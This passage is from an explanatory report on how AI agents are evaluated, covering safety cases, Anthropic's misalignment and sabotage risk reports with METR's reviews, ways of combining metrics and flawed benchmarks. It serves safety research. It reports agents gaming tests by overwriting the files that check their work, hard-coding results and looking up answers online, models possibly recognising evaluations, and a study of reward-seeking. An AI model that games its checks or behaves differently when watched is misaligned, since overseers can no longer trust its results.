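| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The low idle scores for Claude Code and Manus support the claim that an agent can be capable and still do nothing until somebody asks. Airi's lead is much weaker evidence. Presgraves built Airi and was the only rater. Presgraves also observed Airi for about eleven months but scored the other systems mostly from documentation. Airi's idle score for goal formation also depends on a rule that a timer doesn't count as a trigger if the system's internal state determines what it does when it wakes. A rater who rejected that rule would give a lower score.

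The complaint about missing grades applies more to the policies than to METR's time horizons, which range from minutes to days and cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. The scale does add a measure of whether a system starts work by itself, but a higher score is not necessarily better. For example, the refund agent's idle score would rise if it began searching old orders at night and refunding customers who hadn't asked, but the shop would switch it off.

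## Arguing that a system is safe instead of scoring it

A shop could collect autonomy levels, intervention counts and benchmark scores for its refund agent and still not know whether to let it work unsupervised. A score applies only to the tests that produced it, so someone has to argue that the agent's real work will be similar enough to those tests. Advocates of safety cases want developers to write that argument down so that other people can challenge it.

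Safety arguments start from the idea that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings. For this reason, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 seminar for engineers and researchers, calls a "safety metric for ML" (machine learning) a contradiction. Suppose two shops use the same language model to handle refunds. In one, the payment software sends every refund to the card used for the order. In the other, the agent can type in any account number. The model has the same benchmark score in both shops, but a mistake could cost the second one far more.

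### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the agent disclosed one customer's address to another in both high-severity violations in the shop's trial. The shop has since changed the agent's tools and now wants the agent to pay small refunds unsupervised. The shop counts an event as high severity only if the agent sends money to the wrong person or discloses a customer's personal data. A small safety case might look like this.

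| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent can handle refunds of up to £50 without a clerk, with no more than one high-severity violation per 10,000 requests. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The agent cannot send money to the wrong person. |
| Evidence | Payment software outside the agent's control pays only the card used for the order. Testers asked for a different card 500 times, and the software refused every time. |
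| Sub-claim 2 | The agent cannot disclose one customer's data to another person. |
| Evidence | The database gives the agent only the records of the customer who is logged in. A code review found no way round this, and 2,000 staged requests produced no disclosure. |
| Assumption | The person who is logged in really is the customer. |

If both sub-claims hold, the top claim follows, because nothing else counts as high severity. But a test of 2,000 requests with no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 670 (3 ÷ 2,000), so the shop relies on the code review for the rest. A reader who distrusts the review can see which part of the argument to challenge.

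The case could fail if the assumption is wrong. A thief with a stolen password could log in and ask where an order went. The database would correctly return that account's records, the agent would read out the address, and sub-claim 2 would be false. Sub-claim 1 would still hold, since any refund would go to the original card. Testers who always logged in as the genuine customer would not have found the problem, however many requests they ran. The shop could stop the agent from displaying addresses, but would then have to revise the case and test the new version.

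A real safety case for a car or an aircraft can have hundreds of claims. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it.

### UL 4600

The best-known standard for such arguments about autonomous machines is UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case that covers hardware, software and the product's whole life, including maintenance and updates. The developer must state what risk is acceptable and justify it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common oversights, and the developer must address each one or give a reason for not doing so. An independent assessor then checks the case.

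UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so two companies can both conform while accepting different levels of risk. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to suit both delivery robots and lorries. But conformity shows only that a developer has argued its case thoroughly, so a buyer can't use it to rank two products. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, also gives no guidance on how safe is safe enough.

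### Metrics that can prove a claim false

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), metrics that a developer attaches to particular claims in the safety case. Each SPI has a limit, and if field data go past it, the claim is false or at least in doubt. An ordinary performance indicator, such as the average time to pay a refund, instead helps a manager run the business.

The refund agent's case might have three:

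- For sub-claim 1, auditors count refunds that reached the wrong card. A single one would refute the word "cannot".
- For the assumption about logins, the shop counts reports of stolen accounts. If it had expected one a year and gets five a month, the assumption has failed.
- For the payment software, the shop counts how often it blocks the agent. If the designers expected one block a month and see 50 a day, the agent is behaving much worse than they thought, even though no money has gone astray.

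The third kind is valuable because it gives a warning before anyone is harmed. A lapse at Anthropic shows why developers also need to monitor the safeguards themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's own report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Staff might have found the gap much sooner if they had regularly tested the classifier with known dangerous requests and counted how many it caught.

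Field data can also refine a claim even when they don't refute it. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe how some car companies build confidence. A company drives a certain distance crash-free with a safety driver, uses that record to justify driving further without the safety driver, and keeps extending the total. A single crash upsets the statistics, and the company may argue that it was a freak event or that new software has fixed the cause. One solution discussed at the seminar was to treat a strong safety case as a starting estimate and update it with data from use.

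Suppose the shop thinks its safety case is worth as much as having seen one severe violation in 20,000 requests, a rate of 0.5 per 10,000. The agent then commits two severe violations in 5,000 real requests. A simple Bayesian update adds the counts together:

(1 + 2) ÷ (20,000 + 5,000) = 1.2 per 10,000

This is over the limit of one, so the top claim no longer stands. But if the shop had treated its case as equivalent to 10 violations in 200,000 requests, the starting rate would have been the same and the new estimate would be 12 ÷ 205,000, or about 0.59 per 10,000, so the claim would still stand. An overconfident developer can therefore give unfavorable field data very little weight.

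### "As safe as a human driver"

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and the principal technical contributor to UL 4600, argues in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that the threshold set by "at least as safe as a human driver" depends on which driver people have in mind and under what conditions.

The total may also not show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people, including 20 pedestrians, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance would kill 80, including 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 20%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%, a trade pedestrians never agreed to. Koopman also asks who should decide what is safe enough when companies have billions of dollars at stake, and how anyone can know the answer when the first cars go out without safety drivers. He wants the decision to consider uncertainty and the people affected, as well as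 the expected risk.

The case for a simple statistical bar is that people can understand it, outsiders can check it, and a developer whose cars crash too often can't pass it with a well-written argument. Delay also does harm. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) adds that Waymo needed data from real streets to improve, and got them by starting in a small, easy area where its cars were already reliable enough.

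Waymo's results also weaken Koopman's objection, at least as it applies to Waymo. Its cars have reduced injury crashes so much that they would clear most reasonable versions of the bar, and pedestrians have benefited along with everyone else.

But the crash-rate bar couldn't help Waymo decide whether to remove its first safety drivers, because the evidence takes hundreds of millions of miles to collect. It also can't be used to approve next month's software. A regulator could require a safety case before deployment and make the crash rate one of its indicators afterwards.

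### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Frontier AI models have to be judged before there is a record of catastrophes, so the judgment relies more on argument. Anthropic began publishing something close to a safety case in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company argued the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By August 2026 its reports ran to 186 pages, and it had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend.

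Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. These four carry much of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills they would need to act without detection.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely.
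- If a model did have such hidden misalignment, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The claim about hidden misalignment has four sub-claims, about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Two of the sub-claims support only the conclusion "somewhat unlikely".

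Four moderate pieces of evidence can together support a conclusion of "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each has a 20% chance of missing a misaligned model. If these chances are independent, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that defeats all four together, the figure is at least 5%, about 30 times higher. Anthropic lists a limitation that could be such a flaw, namely that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

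Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

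METR therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, which a single safety score could not show. If the risk is low mostly because the models aren't capable enough, each more capable model weakens the argument, so the conclusion may not last.

Reviewers have also challenged Anthropic's reasoning about the risk of its models automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. By November, METR had seen far more of the company's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning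 threshold.

### What an outside assessor needs to see

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not look for evidence that the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and they kept their conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough either. A model can do damage inside the company developing it long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

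In October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment and a proposal for assessing how well a company controls and monitors its own models. One condition is that METR must be free to disclose any redactions and whether important findings depended on them, as it was in the November assessment of research at Anthropic. For that assessment, METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

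Evaluators need access to the training process. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. METR will be able to test versions of the model saved during training, read records of its actions, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It will also set its own priorities within the agreed limits, so it can look for failures that OpenAI didn't think to mention.

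Apollo Research will test four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Each claim is specific enough for evidence to count against it. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

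Anthropic says it has begun to give METR that kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September, after Anthropic's chief executive promised this access, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its reviews have been critical enough to show that it isn't simply a friendly assessor. However, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants at any time, so METR is in a weaker position than a bank inspector.

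### Where safety cases fall short

A safety case makes assumptions visible, but safety cases are hard to compare. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that they have no standard structure, and experts disagree about whether a case is mainly a model for calculation or a way for people to communicate. If one shop argues that its agent is safe for £50 refunds and another argues the same for £500 refunds under different assumptions, a reader can't tell from the two cases which agent is safer.

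Developers can also write a safety case to persuade. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Independent assessment is meant to prevent this, but the assessor has to be willing to reject the conclusion as well as improve the paperwork.

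*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to audit safety cases for the most advanced AI. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This is a good objection to treating an assessor's approval as proof, but a weaker objection to writing safety cases, since a vague claim is easier to spot when the developer has to present the evidence for it.

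The evidence still consists largely of metrics. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly over test results that the model may have weakened by recognising that it was being evaluated. A good case at least shows which claims such a problem affects. If the shop found that its 2,000 staged requests were unrealistic, sub-claim 2 would rest on the code review alone, but the evidence that refunds go to the right card would be as strong as before.

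## Which dimensions matter most, and can they be combined?

Even with a careful safety case, a shop may find that one refund agent finishes more requests while another breaks fewer rules. To choose between them, the shop has to decide which dimensions matter most and whether good results on one can make up for bad results on another.

### What researchers measure

One way to look for an answer is to count what evaluators measure. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents. Technical metrics such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of them, safety metrics in 53%, human-centred metrics such as trust and ease of use in 30%, and economic metrics in 30%. Only 15% included both technical and human-centred metrics.

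The method somewhat favours technical metrics. Two reviewers screened 138 papers, found with search terms that included "benchmark" and "metric", and kept those that proposed or applied an evaluation method. They answered three yes-or-no questions for each category, and a single "yes" was enough to count the paper under that category. A paper that reported one failure rate therefore counted as measuring safety, as did one devoted to dangerous behaviour, so the 53% probably overstates how many papers examined safety closely.

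Some of the percentages also conflict. The review found human-centred metrics in 30% of papers overall, but in 57% of industry papers and 34% of academic ones, and no mix of those two groups could give 30%. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to sort 1,304 papers and found no benchmark that met all their criteria for use by public bodies. Of the 518 papers that did present agent benchmarks:

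- 59.5% used realistic tasks.
- 22.6% linked tasks into a process.
- 20.7% reported cost.
- 2.1% covered public-sector work.
- 1.9% reported fairness between groups of people.

If these features were unrelated, the expected number of papers with all five would be about 0.006, so a result of zero would be almost certain. The model also identified a process in 27% of a shared sample, compared with 9% for human readers, so the true share is probably lower. Safety was not among the required metrics. Rystrøm and colleagues call cost and fairness a starting point, but a benchmark could meet every criterion without measuring harm.

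Such counts show which dimensions researchers neglect, but not which ones matter. Technical metrics may be common because a program can calculate them, and a rare metric may be rare because it is useless. To show that a dimension matters, researchers would have to link it to results in deployment. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe failed deployments, such as a McDonald's drive-through system that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. But they picked cases that went wrong, so readers can't tell whether successful companies had measured anything different.

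### Two agents and five rules

Suppose the shop tests two refund agents. Agent A completes 95% of tasks, breaks a rule in 2% and needs a person's help in 5%. Agent B completes 88%, breaks a rule in 0.2% and needs help in 20%.

To take an average, the shop first turns each measurement into a score where higher is better. A gets 0.95, 0.98 and 0.95, and B gets 0.88, 0.998 and 0.80. The shop could instead put a price on each bad event, for example 50 for a violation, 1 for a failure and 0.2 for an intervention:

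- A: 0.02 × 50 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.06 per task
- B: 0.002 × 50 + 0.12 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.26 per task

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.96 | 0.89 | A | A violation, a failure and an intervention are equally bad |
| Most metrics won | 2 | 1 | A | The size of a difference doesn't matter |
| Tasks completed within the rules | At least 93% | At most 88% | A | A violation is no worse than a failure |
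| No more than 1% violations | Fails | Passes | B | Nothing can make up for a higher rate |
| Cost per task | 1.06 | 0.26 | B | A violation is as bad as 50 failures or 250 interventions |

The equal average ranks the agents exactly as the cost rule would if all three events had the same price, so it is not neutral. B's violation rate is a tenth of A's, which adds only 0.006 to its average, while its extra interventions subtract 0.05. The result also depends on the scale. If the shop gave 0 for a violation rate of 2% and 1 for a rate of zero, A would score 0 for violations and B would score 0.9. The averages would be 0.63 for A and 0.86 for B, so B would rank first with the same equal weights.

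The price of 50 for a violation is hard to defend as an exact figure, but the shop doesn't need one to choose between the agents. With the other prices unchanged, B is cheaper whenever a violation costs more than about 5.6 failures, so a manager who set the price at 10 and one who set it at 500 would both buy B.

The manager can estimate the cost of an intervention from clerks' wages, and perhaps the cost of a failed request from lost sales. But when a violation leaks a customer's address, the customer bears much of the harm and has no say in the shop's calculation, which is a good reason for a regulator to set a ceiling on violations.

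A ceiling has weaknesses too. It treats violation rates of 0.9% and 0.01% alike, and an agent that refuses every request will pass. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% also takes at least 300 tasks, even if the agent commits no violations. If the shop ran 1,000 tasks with each agent, 20 violations would put A clearly above the ceiling and two would put B clearly below it.

None of the five rules accounts for a possible link between B's interventions and its violations. If clerks stopped many violations before they happened, the 0.2% violation rate measures the agent and its clerks together, and it would rise if the shop reduced supervision.

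### When the rule changes the ranking

The choice of rule often matters less than it does for A and B, which change places because they have opposite strengths. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, recalculated its ranking with 11 other formulas, including a geometric mean and the lowest single score. The top three agents stayed the same, and no agent moved more than two places. But the benchmark's penalty for misuse was zero in 81% of trials, so changing its weight could not have much effect.

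Counting the metrics on which one system beats another avoids converting the metrics to a common unit, but with three or more systems it may produce no overall winner. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared older language models on accuracy, speed and brevity. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. By trying different sets of three metrics, they found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects.

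Averaging each model's ranks always produces an overall ranking, but that ranking can depend on which other models are included. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2 to a comparison of 15 models, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus, though neither model's results had changed. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

These problems can be avoided. Majority voting gives a consistent order if the metrics fit certain patterns, and one such pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics checked. The cost rule avoids both problems because an agent's cost depends only on its own results, but somebody has to set the prices.

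### Weighting errors by their consequences

Even within one dimension, systems with equal scores can make very unequal errors. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 500 air traffic control instructions and asked them to pick out details such as the altitude, runway and callsign, which identifies the aircraft. The usual score, F1, combines the share of details a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and gives every detail equal weight.

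One model left out the word "tower" from an instruction to call the tower on a given frequency, and scored 0.909. Another missed the callsign in an instruction to climb, and scored 0.889. A pilot who has the frequency can still reach the tower, but without the callsign nobody knows which aircraft should climb.

Chang and colleagues therefore asked 40 controllers in three countries to rate how serious each kind of error would be. From the ratings they gave the callsign a weight of 1.0 and the name of the control unit 0.2. For a single action, their formula amounts to:

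score = 0.00001^(missed weight ÷ total weight)

In the instruction to climb, the callsign carries 1.0 of a total weight of 2.5, so missing it gives a score of 0.00001^0.4 = 0.01. Missing "tower" still gives 0.824. An ordinary weighted average would have given 0.6 for the missing callsign, because the details the model found would have made up for it.

Most of this severity comes from the formula, not from the controllers' ratings. GPT-5.4 scored 0.541 overall. It would have scored 0.530 if every detail had equal weight, but it scored 0.774 with a weighted average. The constant 0.00001 is there only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and Chang and colleagues report that changing it across four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged. That is inconsistent with their formula, in which a constant of 0.001 would raise the score for the missing callsign from 0.01 to 0.063. The constant,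 which no controller chose, therefore helps to set how harsh the metric is.

The new score matches expert opinion better. On 200 outputs, its correlation with controllers' acceptability ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the weighted average and 0.44 for F1. That supports using consequences in the score, though 0.68 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

Weights also differ between fields. Rabanser and colleagues count a severe violation as four minor ones. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of medical advice, counts a severe error as 24 mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose their multipliers to keep the ranking of systems stable. This is a sensible statistical aim, but it doesn't establish that one severe injury is as bad as 24 mild ones.

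Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of severe errors came from leaving out a necessary action. A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI models. In medicine, an unfinished task can be as dangerous as a forbidden action. If the two-agent example gave a failure the same penalty as a violation, 50, the average penalty per task would be 3.51 for A and 6.14 for B. A hospital could therefore reasonably choose A, even though the same figures lead a shop to choose B.

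### Vetoes inside a score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their average, but other designers include it in a single score and let a violation override the rest. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, breaking one of a task's safety rules reduces the score for that attempt to zero. A would still probably beat B under this rule, because each violation affects A's score on only one task, which is a much weaker penalty than disqualifying the agent.

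*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that caps an agent's weighted average at its lowest score on any critical check. If the shop capped its overall results this way, nothing would change, because A's score for keeping to the rules (0.98) is higher than its average (0.96). *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives patient safety the largest weight in its average, but warns that the result is for ranking agents and is "not a safety gate".

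Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, prefer to report eight dimensions separately, each in a band from 0 to 4. Anyone who wants a total must declare and justify the weights before scoring. This stops a buyer from choosing weights to suit a favourite product, though the weights may still be wrong. The framework also puts an agent in the lowest safety band if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe. Both A and B would be far below that limit, so it wouldn't help a shop with a 1% ceiling.

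### Adding metrics as autonomy rises

Which dimensions matter may also depend on how much the system does alone. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, define five levels of autonomy for business software. At level 0 it only answers questions. Each higher level keeps the metrics of the levels below it, and most add new ones:

| Level | Examples of added metrics |
|---|---|
| 1: drafts text for a person to edit | Unsupported statements, time saved, share of planted errors that reviewers catch |
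| 2: uses tools in a fixed workflow | Success on every one of several repeated runs |
| 3: takes several steps between human checks | Rule violations, resistance to attacks, recovery from faults, unplanned interventions |
| 4: acts alone, with checks afterwards | None |

The proposal saves effort, since a tool that only drafts letters can't pay a refund to the wrong person. But the empty last row is odd, because at level 4 people stop checking actions in advance. An obvious addition would be the time staff take to discover a mistake.

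Because a system with little autonomy can still do damage, Ali and colleagues also grade the consequences of an error from 1 to 4. They set the intensity of testing by averaging this grade with the autonomy level and rounding up. The refund agent can cause customers financial harm, which is grade 4, so it needs the most intensive testing with or without a clerk's approval. That includes simulated attacks, independent validation and monitoring in use. Averaging also means that low autonomy can offset serious consequences. A chatbot that only answers questions about customers' legal rights might have the same consequence grade but an autonomy level of 0. Its testing intensity would be 2, which requires none of those three measures.

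They don't allow such trade-offs between metrics. Before a company can use a system without extra controls, every metric must meet its target even at the unfavourable end of its confidence interval. But good systems will fail more often as the list of metrics grows. If an acceptable agent had an independent 5% chance of failing each of the 18 metrics in their catalogue, it would fail at least one 60% of the time. They suggest setting thresholds only for metrics linked to a material harm.

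A global bank has piloted the framework, but not on its agentic levels. In one trial with equal weights, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 at drafting credit memos by 2.59 to 2.45. Ali and colleagues report that Gemini won by 2.62 to 2.37 when factual accuracy counted for more. But the weights they list add up to 1.15 and produce a near tie, 2.76 for Llama and 2.75 for Gemini. As with ALFUS's weighted averages, a reader who saw only the final scores would not notice the problem.

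### What evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about facts. Ali and colleagues predict that requiring agents to pass every metric will lead to fewer approvals that a company later reverses than any weighted average would. A company could check this by applying both rules to the test results of agents it has already deployed, then comparing the verdicts with what happened. The check would be incomplete because there is no record of how rejected agents would have performed in use. A similar study could test whether measuring trust or ease of use improves predictions of which deployments fail. Audits could also replace some of the invented prices with real ones, such as the cost of tracing and correcting a refund sent to the wrong person.

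Per 1,000 requests, choosing B over A means 18 fewer violations, 70 more unfinished requests and 150 more interventions. For each violation it avoids, the shop accepts about four more unfinished requests and eight more interruptions for its clerks. No study could determine whether that exchange is worthwhile, because two people could agree on all of those numbers and still disagree about how many unfinished refunds are worth one leaked address. The shop can decide what its clerks' time is worth, but its customers, or a regulator acting for them, have a stronger claim to decide how much risk to their money and privacy is acceptable.

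## Do test results predict behaviour in use?

An official deciding which refund agents may work unsupervised could license any agent that scores well enough on an approved test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend something similar within companies, which could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real customers, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. Alternatively, the official could distrust tests, allow an agent only limited use at first, and expand that use only if the agent performs well.

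People who distrust test results often cite agents such as Replit's, which did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. These cases show that an agent can do well in an assessment and still fail. They can't show how often this happens, because that would also require counting the agents that passed and then worked well.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the chain of inferences behind any decision to deploy an agent because of its score: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that this ability carries over to real work, and that the agent will do that work safely.

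### Tests with wrong answers

The best-studied faulty test is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used to measure reliability. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every task by hand, and Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 because of the errors it found.

In one task, a customer has had a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

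Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions, averaging over three runs.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 came last on the original tasks, but the scores were so close that chance could explain the order. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first, 20 points ahead of Qwen3. A buyer relying on the original test would have had no reason to prefer either model.

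Some of the increase may come from easier tasks. In 31 of the 50, the customer's instructions lacked detail, such as which of two credit cards to use, and the new version adds it. This makes the marking fairer, but real customers are often vague, so the corrected test may also be less realistic.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks, unaware of much of this work, and found 25 faulty ones. Nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Leaving them out raised the average pass^5 (the share of tasks solved in all five runs) of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. That implies an average pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The auditors had started by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to notice errors that lowered scores than ones that raised them.

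A test can also pass an agent that should fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that 38% of the airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged. A program that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

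Zhu and colleagues turned their experience into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The size and direction of the errors varied:

- On SWE-Lancer, a test of programming, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the files that checked its work.
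- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its checks covered too few kinds of input.
- On OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

A regulator therefore can't correct for faulty tests by demanding a higher score, because the agent that does nothing would still gain from the faults and a good agent might fail.

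Wrong answer keys also distort measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked better calibrated without the faulty tasks, because an agent that is confident and correct appears overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. Newer tests also contain errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two bookings and asks what the other flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The answer key required $1,628, which included the bookings the customer had asked to cancel.

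Faulty tests should be repaired, and these audits show that people can repair them. The faults alone don't justify preferring evidence from use, which also requires somebody to decide whether each refund was right.

### Credit without doing the task

An agent can also get the right answer in a way that wouldn't be possible in real work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and used a language model to search some of the logs. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two tests of scientific programming, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into the code so that the code would pass.

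Test questions also leaked through one scaffold supplied with τ-bench, which included some of them among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched logs from its earlier evaluations and published counts of the shortcuts that worked.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Shortcut | Cases detected |
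|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 40 | Finding the solution online | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 498 | Reading a later version of the code | Two by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passing the checks without a real repair | Five by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | 15 | Causing the required damage without using the intended flaw | Several tasks, by several models |

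Most of these shortcuts had little effect on scores. o4-mini's five cases raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by one percentage point. A shortcut could change the score more on a short test such as CVE-Bench, where each task is worth almost seven points. Attempts were also much more common than successes. Every model guessed at the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and no guess was right.

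The models CAISI tested are now old, and Kouremetis later found cheating in more than a third of the passes by a group of newer models. NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks are meant to predict behaviour, so evaluators need to know whether a success would survive a small change in the agent or its surroundings. They are responding to some people's objection that a success counts however the agent achieved it. In one CVE-Bench task, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap a server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the server stopped responding.

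A test result achieved through a shortcut can still help predict behaviour in use if the shortcut would also work outside the test. Flooding might well take down a real server, so that result is still some evidence of the danger. An agent that looks up the answers to a customer-service test has learned nothing useful to a shop, because real refund decisions have no published answers.

### Agents that respond to the grader

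In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often decides which of a model's outputs earn a reward. A model trained this way may learn to do what its user wants, or to do what it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in either case as long as both lead to the same actions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The experiment had four steps:

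1. Write a set of invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. Write a second set that implies the reverse.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies hold opposite beliefs.
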